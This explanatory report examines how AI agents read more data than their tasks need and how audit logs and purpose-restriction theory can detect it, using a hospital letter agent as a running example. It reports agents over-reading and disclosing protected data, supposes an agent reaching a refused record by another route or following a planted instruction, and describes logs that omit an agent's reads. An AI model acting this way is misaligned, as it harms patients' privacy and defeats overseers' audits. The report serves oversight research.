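| PrivacyPeek (Zhang and colleagues) | Tasks in which the agent received a listed out-of-scope item | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7–52% |
| AgentSCOPE (Ngong and colleagues) | Scenarios with an inappropriate data flow before the final message | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 | 82–94% |
| PrivacySkills (Biéchy and colleagues) | Valid runs that used the confidential source | Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 | 10–45% |
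| ToolPrivacyBench (Hu and colleagues) | Opportunities to pass on a needless fact that the agent took | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10–29% |

These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The tests all show that an agent can finish its task correctly and still take in or pass on data it did not need.

### Do newer models over-read less?

The strongest models in PrivacyPeek and AgentSCOPE came out in 2025. The best evidence on what later models read comes from *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, November 2026), which gave five models clinical tasks about 100 synthetic patients. One tool returned names, addresses and other identifiers, and its description included an instruction to use it only when a task required them. Five of the nine tasks, such as judging the stage of a kidney disease, did not require identifiers.

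Claude Opus 4.8 never called the identifier tool in those five tasks. GPT-5.5 called it in 0.5% of trials under an ordinary system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), never under stricter ones, and in 21% of trials when the prompt pushed it to gather everything. Excluding trials with that last prompt, GPT-OSS-120b called the tool in 11% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 19% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24%.

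Those averages combine rates that varied widely with the user's wording. When the user only asked for the task, the three weaker performers opened the identifiers in about 1% of trials or fewer. When the user claimed, without evidence, that all tool calls had approval, the same three opened them in 43% to 76% of trials. A reviewer who finds an over-read should therefore look at the request as well as the agent.

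Some of the drop from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4 to zero for Claude Opus 4.8 may be progress, but Lee and colleagues tested an easier situation than most of the seven kinds in PrivacyPeek, with all the identifiers behind one tool that had a clear warning. They also ran Opus 4.8 only once, with one set of wordings. Someone would need to run PrivacyPeek on the newer models to tell how much has changed.

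*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents on 936 office tasks, some of them built on the newer models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents disclosed protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks. The researchers had worded the tasks to invite oversharing and put the protected facts in documents the agent would naturally open, so the figures are weak evidence about needless reading. But they suggest that newer models still often include information the recipient doesn't need.

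### Is a useful extra read a fault?

Suppose the letter agent finds a surprising kidney value and opens the patient's previous result to check whether someone mistyped the new one. If the new value is right, the agent could have written the same letter without the previous result. Zhang and colleagues' rule would count this check as an over-read, though many clinicians would call it good practice.

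One reason for a strict minimum scope is that a reviewer can apply it. Almost any read might have turned out to be useful, so a rule that excuses potentially useful reads would excuse nearly everything, including reading the full record of every booked patient. The strict rule also protects people who gain nothing from the extra reads. After each PrivacyPeek task, Zhang and colleagues asked the agent a question aimed at the protected information. The agent disclosed some of that information in 79% to 93% of the tasks where it had over-read, depending on the model. Some of these disclosures may not have come from the extra data, because agents also disclosed protected facts in tasks with no detected over-read.

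The benefits of extra reading can also be hard to find. Lee and colleagues compared three models' answers from trials with and without a needless look at the identifiers, and found no clear gain in completeness for any model. Their analysis allowed for an improvement of at most 0.15 points on a four-point scale. However, the two models that graded the answers often disagreed. A patient's address was also never likely to improve a judgement about kidneys, though an earlier laboratory result might.

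Researchers who build these tests know the right answer in advance and make sure that an agent can reach it without reading widely. An agent working with real records has no such guarantee, and extra reading sometimes prevents a serious mistake.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied requests such as cancelling a flight for "Sophia Silva" when two bookings have that name. In one version, the search showed only the first booking but reported a total of two. Across 36 older agents, 54% of runs acted on the visible booking. Agents rarely acted in runs where they opened the second booking, but they acted in about three quarters of the runs where they didn't. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened the second booking and never acted.

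Strictly speaking, even this read was unnecessary. Once the agent knew there were two bookings, it had enough information to ask which one the user meant, and Zhao and colleagues accept that it may ask without looking further. The older agents mostly didn't ask unless they had looked. Since the agents chose whether to look, the comparison doesn't prove that looking made them careful. But a rule against opening the second booking might protect one Sophia Silva's privacy and cause the other to lose her flight.

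Pressure to read less can also stop an agent from reading what it needs. When Lee and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 not to open identifiers unless strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4% of the identifier reads that its tasks required. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, when working through sets of files, Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of 100 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 39 and GPT-5.6-luna in 22. An operator that rewards only low exposure rates may end up with an agent that leaves important files unopened.

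The strict definition is still better for counting over-reads, as long as nobody assumes that every over-read is a fault. The kidney check was probably justified, but reading the employee's record probably wasn't. If a check is foreseeable, the operator can include it in the scope, for instance by allowing the agent to read the previous result whenever a new one is far outside the normal range. Zhang and colleagues recommend that in real use the workflow's owner set the scope with a data steward or another expert, and that a person review unclear items.

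Better tools can remove some of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues gave a simulated shop a second customer with the same name and postcode as an existing one. When the search returned the added customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then replaced the search with one that required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. When customers knew their street and gave it truthfully, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had without the added customer. A hospital could build the letter agent's date-of-birth check into its search tool in the same way.

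## What must the log record before a read can be checked?

Before a reviewer can check a read, the log has to show which task the read belonged to, what the agent requested and what it received. A typical hospital log row shows that someone opened a record but rarely shows whether the task required it. The log also has to include every read, which is hard to confirm because a missing entry leaves no visible gap.

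### One read, field by field

In the letter example, the agent opened the record of a person who wasn't booked but whose name appeared in a note. A usable log entry for that read might look like this, with invented values.

| Field | Entry | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | T-0412 | Which reads belong together, and whether this one came from the letters or from another job |
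| Stated purpose | "Follow-up letters for the 40 patients booked tomorrow", saved at 14:02 | What to check the read against |
| Requesting person | Nurse, staff number 2217 | Whether she had the authority to give the task, and whom to ask what it meant |
| Agent and model version | Letter agent 3.1, with the exact model version | Whether the version that made the read is still in use |
| Query arguments | patient = 88213, fields = "*" | Whether the agent requested too much or the tool returned too much |
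| Data returned | Patient 88213, with the names of all 64 fields | Whether the agent over-read, and whose data it received |
| Time | 14:06:31 | Whether the read came before or after a cancellation or a change of purpose |
| Previous step | Step 57: clinic note of patient 40117 | What the agent had seen just before the read |

A reviewer needs both the query arguments and the returned data, although the two can look like duplicates. Ten of the letter agent's reads returned a booked patient's full record. If the arguments contain an asterisk, the agent requested every field, and the operator should change the agent's instructions or permissions. If they name only two laboratory values, the tool returned more than the agent requested, and the operator should repair the tool.

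The link to the previous step makes this read look less suspicious, because the note in step 57 mentioned this person, a relative of the patient. Without the link, the reviewer sees a stranger's record in the list with no explanation for it.

An operator can also store the agent's own reason for the read, labelled as the agent's account.

### Five conditions, and what one missing field does

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet before a reviewer can reach a defensible verdict.

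1. Action recoverability. The log has an entry for each relevant action, with enough fields to reconstruct it.

2. Lifecycle coverage. The log includes refusals, retries, approvals and hand-overs as well as the calls that succeeded. Suppose the system refused the letter agent's request for the employee's record, and the agent then reached the same record through a surname search. Without an entry for the refusal, the search looks like simple clumsiness.

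3. Policy checkability. The log has the fields on which the organisation's rules depend.

4. Responsibility attribution. A reviewer can trace the read back through any tools and other agents to the person who asked for the task.

5. Evidence integrity. Nobody can change the entries later without leaving a sign.

The third condition leads to a proposition. Let π be a rule, L the log, and F the set of fields the rule depends on. If some field in F is missing from every entry that could help decide the rule, then π(L) = ⊥, the undecidable verdict.

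Suppose the hospital lets the letter agent read a patient's previous kidney result only when the new one is far outside the normal range. To check this rule, a reviewer needs the value of the new result. If the log stores the names of the returned fields but not their values, the reviewer can never tell whether the agent followed the rule. Nian and colleagues concede that the proposition is not deep, but it means that someone has to list the fields each rule needs before the agent's first run.

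The proposition concerns what a reviewer can decide from the log alone. In this case the reviewer could look outside the log and find the kidney result in the laboratory database, provided nobody has corrected it since the agent saw it. The proposition also covers only rules that a program can check. "Read only what the letter needs" becomes such a rule once somebody lists the fields a letter needs.

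### How good are agents' records now, and what would better ones cost?

Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects as evidence that current agents fall short. The scan found 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% were tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

This is indirect evidence about logs. The scan looked for security weaknesses in code, not for missing log fields, and Nian and colleagues reason that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That seems plausible, but a project could have carelessly written tools and an excellent log. The six projects include research software from 2023 and 2024 but no commercial product, so the number is weak evidence about the agent a hospital might buy today.

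The evidence on how much checking and recording calls slows an agent is more useful. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each of a model's tool calls before it runs, checks it against the operator's rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Aegis stores the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision in a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. For the letter agent's 46 records, at one call each, the total delay would be about 0.4 seconds.

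The slowdown from logging is therefore a poor reason to record less. The measurement doesn't include the cost of storing the entries for years or having someone review them. Aegis records which agent made the call but not every agent that passed the work along, so it captures only part of the chain of responsibility. The same research group built the scanner and Aegis, and has not yet shown a complete review of one working system.

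### An intact log may still be incomplete

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on four levels. At the first and lowest, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. At the second, users can add entries but not delete or reorder them. The third level uses hashes, short codes computed from data that change if the data change. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next. At the fourth level, the system also signs the entries so that an outsider can verify them.

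These measures protect entries that are in the log, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (October 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, shows that they can't reveal a missing entry. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the letter agent reads 46 records and logs all 46. In the second, it also reads a 47th, which breaks the rules, and leaves that read out of the log. The two logs are identical, and every hash and signature verifies in both. A reviewer who has only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, and so can't safely conclude that the agent stayed within the rules.

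The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an agent's software kept about itself. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

The remedy is a second record that the agent and its team don't write. For reads, the obvious candidate is the database's own log. The reviewer compares the two logs to find reads that the agent's log omits and reads that appear only there. A read that appears only in the agent's log may be invented, or the agent may have read a saved copy instead of the database.

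This method misses the agent's reads of saved copies. If someone exports the booking list and the laboratory results to a spreadsheet for the agent, the database records one export by a member of staff and none of the agent's reads. The proof also assumes that the second writer is accurate and that the agent's team has no control over it, but in a small hospital the same few people may run both systems.

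Violations are easier to establish than compliance. One authentic entry for the employee's record can contradict the claim that the agent opened only booked patients' records, even if half the log is missing. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the log captured every read. A hospital that reports "no violations found" should explain how it knows the log was complete.

The paper's other condition concerns approvals. In its invented example, a document agent sends an e-mail after a user apparently clicks to confirm in the chat window. The agent's own interface recorded the click, but the firm's policy required a grant from a separate authorisation server, and the server had no grant naming the recipient and the attachment. The same problem arises when the letter agent asks the nurse whether it may open one more record. The agent's own software writes the entry "user confirmed", which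 doesn't show which record or fields she approved. The approval should come from a separate system and name the patient and the fields. Even then, it doesn't show that she understood what she was approving.

### Three failures in practice

A service account is a login for software instead of a person. Hospitals may give several agents the same one because someone has to set up and maintain each account. If the letter agent, a billing agent and a nightly backup all log in as "svc-records", a reviewer cannot tell from the database's log which of them opened the employee's record. Sharing an account also makes the comparison between the two logs less reliable. In another case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the mail server's log lists four e-mails from an agent's account, but the agent's own log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may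 have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account, so the reviewer has to leave the question undecided. Giving each agent its own account removes much of the doubt, and passing the task number to the database with every query also helps.

In the second failure, the log stores the query but not the data it returned. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that omits both the arguments and the returned data, so it scores well for the number of actions it covers but badly for how much a reviewer can reconstruct. Storing the arguments alone is not enough. Suppose the letter agent searched for a surname and the tool returned five people. If the log has only the surname, a reviewer can run the search again, but by then one of the five may have changed her name and two new patients may have registered. A query for "all fields" will also return more after the hospital adds new fields.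 The log needs at least the record numbers and field names that the tool returned at the time.

The third failure is a read that leaves no log entry. In September 2026, the health records company Epic disclosed flaws of this kind. Its chief security officer, Stirling Martin, told the New York Times that certain configurations of MyChart, Epic's portal to medical records, could let someone view records without the access appearing in the audit trail, according to PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*. Epic found the flaws by testing its software with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills.

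Hospitals and clinics use MyChart with more than 320 million patient records, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026). Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said the company had paused hundreds of projects to work on security, although a spokeswoman later said the development schedule had not changed since August. *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026) adds that the test did not establish whether an intruder could also change records.

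Neither Faulkner nor the company reported a breach. But for a hospital with an affected configuration, an audit trail with no suspicious entries would have been weak evidence that no breach had occurred, because an intruder using the flaw would have left no such entries. Other evidence, such as network traffic records, might have revealed an intrusion.

The Microsoft 365 Copilot case of 2025 is closer to an agent's reads. Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarise an organisation's files. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who worked at the security company Pistachio, noticed that it sometimes used a file without the audit log showing it. He found this by accident while testing a product that relied on the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how a user could also cause this deliberately. Microsoft rated the problem "important", scheduled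 a full fix for 17 August, and told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. Another researcher had reported the same problem a year earlier.

Korman wrote that a user could open a file without leaving a trace. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) explains more fully that the log had an entry for the conversation, but without the file's name. heise online's *AI assistant* similarly describes an empty log entry. Whether the whole entry or only the file's name is missing hardly matters to a reviewer who searches the log for everyone who opened a salary file, because the search finds nothing either way.

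Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix and found the file names in the log. Entries from before the fix may still lack them. Even when it works, the log records Copilot's reads as Copilot interactions, not as ordinary file-access events, so a reviewer has to search for both.

### What the law and the standards require

eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, part of the HIPAA Security Rule, requires US hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic health information, so storing logs without reviewing them isn't enough. The section also requires a unique name or number for tracking each user. It includes software programs among those that can have access rights, but doesn't specify whether an agent counts as a user that needs its own name or number. It doesn't list the fields a log entry must contain or require a purpose for each read.

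The text on audit controls in HIPAA's Security Rule is short and old. The US health department has moved its projected date for final changes to the rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which expects only some of the proposed changes to survive. A separate proposal would loosen the certification requirements for health record software. The *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists "auditable events and tamper-resistance" and "audit report(s)" among the criteria to remove. Hospitals would still have to meet HIPAA's requirement, but they would learn less from a certificate about whether the software they buy can help them do so.

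Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the article does not name the records that would settle a particular question. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to, so an agent that fills in routine letters might not qualify.

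These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

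The standards were still unfinished in September 2026. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, as a final draft, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, as under approval. The Internet Engineering Task Force has a working draft on the identity and authorisation of agents. It requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. These include the action the agent requested, but not the arguments that determine the action's effect. An entry that meets this minimum could show that the letter agent queried the patient database without showing whose record it requested. An operator that needs to check reads will have to choose additional fields itself.

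### The log is itself a sensitive record

A log detailed enough for all of this can become a second copy of the data it is supposed to protect. If the hospital stores everything the letter agent received, the log will contain ten patients' full records and whatever the agent saw about the employee, all outside the system that normally controls access to those records. Query arguments can also reveal private information, since a search for one person's psychiatric notes suggests that those notes exist.

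Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that an intruder who takes over an administrator's account could harvest such data from a log. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a law firm's warning that the other side in a lawsuit could also demand files that a log shows Copilot opened for a user, even if Copilot only opened them briefly during a search.

Data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, so an operator can't cite its logging duties to justify keeping everything forever. Nian and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the exposure of personal data, including selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but say they have not established which of these preserve enough detail for a review.

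For the letter agent, the hospital could leave most values out of the log, because record numbers and field names are enough to identify all 16 over-reads. The rule about the previous kidney result needs a value, but the laboratory tool could log "outside normal range: yes" instead of the number. The hospital could also store a hash of the returned data, so that a reviewer who later obtains a copy can confirm that it matches what the agent saw. The hash would have to include a secret key, because a blood test has perhaps a few hundred possible results, and without a key anyone could hash them all and find the match.

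When the returned text matters, as with the note that mentioned a relative, the hospital can keep it in a separate encrypted store. Reviewers would work from the short entries and open the full text only for a flagged read, with a second person's approval. The hospital could delete the full text soon after the review closes and keep the short entries longer. Neither the agent nor the team that runs it should be able to edit either store. A reviewer who opens the full text is also reading patient data, so that read needs its own log entry and stated purpose.

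## What can a log prove about the purpose of a read?

A complete log can sometimes prove that a read did not serve the stated purpose, but it can almost never prove that the read did. In the running example, the employee's record contributes nothing to any of the 40 letters, so a reviewer can rule out the nurse's purpose as the reason for opening it. The 30 narrow reads fit the letters perfectly, but they would also fit a plan to collect blood results for someone else.

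Three computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University worked out a theory of this between 2011 and 2013, with human staff in mind. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) point out that earlier methods for enforcing privacy rules relied on someone's intuition to list which actions were for which purposes. They wanted a definition of "for a purpose" that a program could apply to a log.

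### An action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan

Under one definition, an action is for a purpose if someone chooses it while planning to achieve that purpose, whether or not the action achieves it. A doctor who orders a test to reach a diagnosis has ordered it for treatment, even if the test shows nothing.

The alternative is to judge by results, so that an action is for treatment only if it improves the treatment. Tschantz, Datta and Wing compared the two definitions in an online survey of 187 people, reported in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*. Each person read four versions of a story in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital allows this only for treating the patient.

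| Case worker's plan | Treatment | People who thought the case worker obeyed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 97% |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 95% |
| Save the hospital money | Succeeded | 24% |
| Save the hospital money | Failed | 17% |

In the survey, the plan changed people's answers by more than 70 percentage points, while the result changed them by at most 7. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may overstate the plan's effect, because the stories mentioned the plan and so prompted people to think about it. The stories also told people what the plan was, which a reviewer doesn't know. A log records only actions, so the reviewer has to work out which plans could have produced them.

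### A model of the job

Working backwards requires a description of the job that a program can use to search for the best plan. Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices with uncertain results. It has five parts, shown here with invented values for the letter agent.

| Part | What it is | For the letter agent |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the agent can be in | "Has the blood sugar value for this patient but not the kidney value" |
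| Actions | What the agent can do | Query the kidney value, write the letter, stop |
| Transition probabilities | The chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state | The query returns a value 95% of the time and nothing 5% of the time |
| Rewards | How much an action in a given state serves the purpose | 1 for a finished letter, 0 for everything else |
| Discount factor, γ | A number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less | With γ = 0.9, a letter that comes one step later is worth 0.9 |

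A plan specifies one action for every state. The optimal plan is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward from the first action, r₁ the reward from the second, and so on. E means the average over all possible random outcomes.

Only the model's rewards depend on the purpose. A reviewer who suspects that someone was working for profit rather than for patients can therefore change the rewards and keep the same states, actions and probabilities. The reviewer can then compare the log with the best plans for each purpose.

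### Why "necessary" is too strict

A sequence of actions can achieve a purpose and still include steps unrelated to it. Counting only the necessary steps would exclude these, but it would also exclude some steps that were taken for the purpose. Suppose a doctor can reach a diagnosis either by sending the record to a specialist or by ordering an MRI. Neither step is necessary, because the other would also work, but whichever one the doctor chooses is for the diagnosis.

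Tschantz and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, non-redundancy. An action is non-redundant if removing it from the actual sequence, with the rest unchanged, would leave the purpose less well served. For a doctor who chose the specialist, removing that step leaves no diagnosis, so the step is non-redundant. If the X-ray had already made the problem clear, the step would be redundant.

The same condition works for an agent that could find a kidney value in either the laboratory database or the clinic's summary. Whichever read supplied the value is non-redundant. If the agent reads both, removing either read leaves the letter intact, so both would count as redundant under the informal version. The mathematical version avoids this by applying the condition to each action at the moment it happened. The agent lacked the value before the first read and already had it before the second,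 so only the second is redundant.

This theory would not catch the ten full-record reads. Each supplied the two values that a letter needed, so none is redundant. A query for all fields takes the same single step as a query for two and leads to the same letter. If only finished letters earn a reward, a plan that reads everything about every booked patient is optimal. Tschantz, Datta and Wing confirm in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* that a purpose restriction does not require anyone to use as little information as possible.

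To make the model cover data minimisation too, a reviewer can add a small penalty for each field read. At 0.001 per field, the penalty is 0.064 for a full record of 64 fields and 0.002 for the two laboratory values alone. The narrow query then scores better, so the ten broad reads no longer fit any optimal plan.

### The test, applied to an X-ray

The test compares two sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a sequence of states and actions. One set contains every behaviour that could have produced the log. The other contains every behaviour that could come from an optimal, non-redundant plan for the stated purpose, whatever chance did along the way. If the two sets have nothing in common, the person or agent was not following such a plan. Tschantz and colleagues write this as

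log⁻¹(ℓ) ∩ nbehv(rᵖ) = ∅

where ℓ is the log, rᵖ stands for the rewards under purpose p, and ∅ is the empty set. Under an "only for" rule, an empty overlap means a violation.

A complete log fits only one behaviour. With each missing detail, more behaviours fit the log, and it becomes more likely that at least one of them is allowed by the stated purpose. For example, if the log omits field names, a reviewer can't tell a full-record read from a narrower one, so the test finds no violation.

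Tschantz and colleagues work through the example of a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice with a new technique for analysing X-rays. The doctor takes a patient's X-ray and sends the record to his practice. The hospital allows this only for treatment. He says he needed a diagnosis, but he could also have made the referral for profit.

In the model, the X-ray is clear with probability 0.9, and the doctor can make a diagnosis at once. With probability 0.1 it is unclear, and only the practice's test can enable a diagnosis, which it does with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12 however he reaches it, and every other action is worth 0. Tschantz and colleagues leave the discount factor open, so the table uses 0.9 for illustration.

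| What the log shows | Best action for treatment | Value of the best action | Value of sending the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The X-ray is clear, and the doctor sends the record before making a diagnosis | Diagnose at once | 12 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | Violation |
| The X-ray is unclear, and the doctor sends the record before making a diagnosis | Send the record | 8.64 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | Inconclusive |

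When the X-ray is clear, sending the record only delays the diagnosis, so no optimal plan for treatment includes sending it. This holds for any discount factor below 1.

When the X-ray is unclear, sending the record is the best thing the doctor can do for the patient, so the test finds no violation. But suppose he cares only about money, and each referral is worth 9 to him while a diagnosis is worth nothing. Sending the record also serves that purpose, so the log can't show whether he did it for treatment or for profit.

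The verdict on the clear X-ray also depends on the model. Tschantz and colleagues assume that a second opinion would not improve the diagnosis. If it raised the diagnosis's value from 12 to 14, sending the record would be worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, more than an immediate diagnosis, and would no longer count as a violation.

### Refuting a purpose is easier than proving one

An empty overlap rules the purpose out, but finding an overlap doesn't prove it, because other purposes may lead to exactly the same actions. Such a purpose usually exists outside trivial cases, and Tschantz and colleagues consider proving compliance "practically impossible". This doesn't trouble them much, because someone whose behaviour always fits the permitted purpose is at worst doing what that purpose calls for, but for another reason.

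This is less reassuring for reads than for referrals. After a read, the reader has the data, and what they do with it may depend on why they wanted it. If text planted in a document had told the letter agent to collect kidney values for an outsider, the 30 narrow reads would look the same in the log. The difference would appear only when the agent sent the values somewhere. Clearing a read therefore means only that it fits the task, and the reviewer still has to check where the data went.

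"Not for" rules reverse the asymmetry. To check that a doctor did not act for profit, the reviewer builds the model with profit as the reward. If the log fits no optimal plan for profit, the doctor obeyed the rule. If it does fit one, the reviewer learns very little, because the same actions may have had a permitted purpose. Tschantz and colleagues suggest investigating only logs that fit the forbidden purpose but not a permitted one. An investigation of the unclear X-ray would probably be inconclusive, because the doctor can always say the patient needed it.

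### How the audit algorithm works

The 2011 version of the algorithm has two steps, which catch needless actions at different points in a task.

1. Check for redundancy. For each action in the log, the program calculates the highest total reward that could still follow from it. If that total is zero or less, stopping would have been at least as good, so the action was redundant. Suppose the letter agent finishes its 40th letter and then opens the employee's record. There are no more letters to write, so the read has no value and fails this check.

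2. Check for optimality. The program solves the model once with a free choice of actions. It then solves it again with the logged actions forced, by attaching a huge penalty to every alternative. If the forced version is worth less, the log does not fit an optimal plan. Suppose the agent opens the employee's record before its fifth letter instead. The read passes the first check, because 36 letters are still to come. But it delays all 36 by one step, so it fails the second.

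Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)*, simplified this so that the program solves the model only once. It calculates V\*(s), the best total reward available from state s, and Q\*(s, a), the total from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average of V\*(s′) over the possible next states s′

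The program first checks that the logged behaviour is possible in the model. It then reports a violation if Q\*(s, a) is less than V\*(s), or if Q\*(s, a) is zero or less and the action is anything but "stop".

Solving a large model exactly takes a long time, so their program uses an approximation. If the model is right, the approximation never reports a false violation, but it misses some real ones. It can never catch a redundant action that doesn't harm the total, such as the read after the 40th letter. A reviewer could catch that read with a simple rule against any reads after the last letter.

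On a small laptop of the time, checking one log took between 1.3 and 27 seconds with a model of 1,088 states, and between about 4 and 70 minutes with 16,250 states. Computers are faster now, but the number of states can grow much faster than their speed. If each of 40 patients has two values that the agent may or may not have read, there are 2⁸⁰ combinations, about a trillion trillion. The reviewer could avoid this by treating each letter as a separate job with four combinations, if no patient's letter depends on another patient's record.

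#### May a doctor read a record just in case?

Tschantz and colleagues also used the algorithm to write a rule about reading records. Regional exchanges in the United States store patient records from many providers, and a doctor may use them only for treatment. It is not obvious whether this allows a doctor to read the record of someone who might become their patient.

In their model, reading a record improves the care of one patient, while spending the same time on medical literature improves the care of every patient. They ran 33 versions with different probabilities. When a given patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next to arrive, reading the record was justified only if it improved that patient's care about 9,700 times as much as studying would. An exchange could turn this into a simple instruction not to read a record unless the patient is much more likely than average to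 need care.

That answer depends on the doctor's time being limited. An agent can read thousands of records in the time a doctor needs for one, without giving up hours of study. Under the same model, an agent might be justified in reading every record in the exchange in case some turn out to be useful. The limit would have to come from a penalty on each read to account for the patient's privacy, and someone at the exchange would have to decide how large that penalty should be.

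### From opening data to using them

An agent may have a good reason to open a record but no permission to use everything in it. The 2013 paper by Tschantz and colleagues extends the theory to this situation. In their example, an advertising network promises not to use a visitor's gender for marketing. Its database returns the gender along with other details, so the fact that the network opened the record doesn't show whether it kept its promise.

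The network can choose among three advertisements.

| Advertisement | Reward if the visitor is a woman | Reward if the visitor is a man | Average if the network ignores gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A network that uses gender will look it up, then show A to women and C to men. The lookup takes a step, but at a discount factor of 0.9 the advertisement is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is more than the 7 from showing B without a lookup. A network that keeps its promise has to plan as if it did not know the gender and could not find out. With equal numbers of men and women, its best choice is to show B to everyone.

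Tschantz and colleagues call this simulated ignorance. The auditor models two observations as identical if they differ only in the forbidden information, then solves for the best plan. This requires a more general model, a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent is unsure of the true state and updates its beliefs as it learns more. If the log shows that the network gave a woman advertisement A, the network's behaviour does not fit the best plan under ignorance, so it fails the audit.

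This could help a reviewer judge the consequences of the letter agent's ten full-record reads. Suppose one of those records mentions depression. The agent over-read the record whether or not it used that entry, but the patient may reasonably want to know whether the entry affected the letter. Under simulated ignorance, the reviewer would work out the best letter a writer could produce without seeing the entry, and compare it with the agent's letter.

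What Tschantz and colleagues call the cognitive definition of compliance requires the network to have actually planned without the information, while the behaviourist definition requires only that its actions match those of a network that did. A log can test only the behaviourist definition, which can miss cases where the network used the information. Suppose advertisement B comes in two equally good designs, one blue and one green, and the network shows blue to women and green to men. Either design would be an optimal choice for a network that didn't know the person's gender, so both choices pass the audit even though gender determined the design. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the auditor could detect this by comparing how the network treats a woman with how it treats a man.

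### Does the theory work for AI agents?

The test assumes that whoever made the reads always chose the best available action. Tschantz and colleagues concede that this standard is unrealistically high for people, and it is for language models too. The agents in PrivacyPeek over-read even though nobody was attacking or misleading them. If reading needless fields carried a penalty, the audit algorithm would report a violation for reads like these. The reads would indeed fall outside an optimal plan for the task, but a reviewer would have no evidence that the agent had some other purpose.

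According to the 2013 paper, a failed audit can mean that the agent was pursuing another purpose, used information it should have ignored, had a different model of its surroundings, or planned badly. Several of these could explain why the agent in the running example looked up the four namesakes. It may have followed a planted instruction to look up those people, treated a surname search as the only way to find a patient, or known of a better search and failed to use it.

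Reviewers can fairly assume that an experienced nurse has basic competence, so a pointless read gives them some reason to suspect curiosity. When an agent makes a pointless read, a poor search is often the more likely explanation. The operator can narrow the search tool without first determining why the agent used it that way.

The algorithm also assumes that an agent follows a fixed plan and always takes the same action in the same state. If the log shows two different actions from one state, the program reports a violation. This can produce false results because language models usually have some randomness in their output. A sensible agent may also search by surname, find nothing and then search by date of birth. The reviewer can prevent a false result in the second case by including the failed search in the state, since the agent has learned something from it.

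The greatest obstacle is building the model. The reviewer needs to know what the agent could have done as well as what it did, with a probability and a reward for each possibility. Tschantz and colleagues call this difficult and hope for methods that would not need a full model. Building one for the letter agent seems manageable, because the tools define the possible actions and the letter template shows which values earn a reward.

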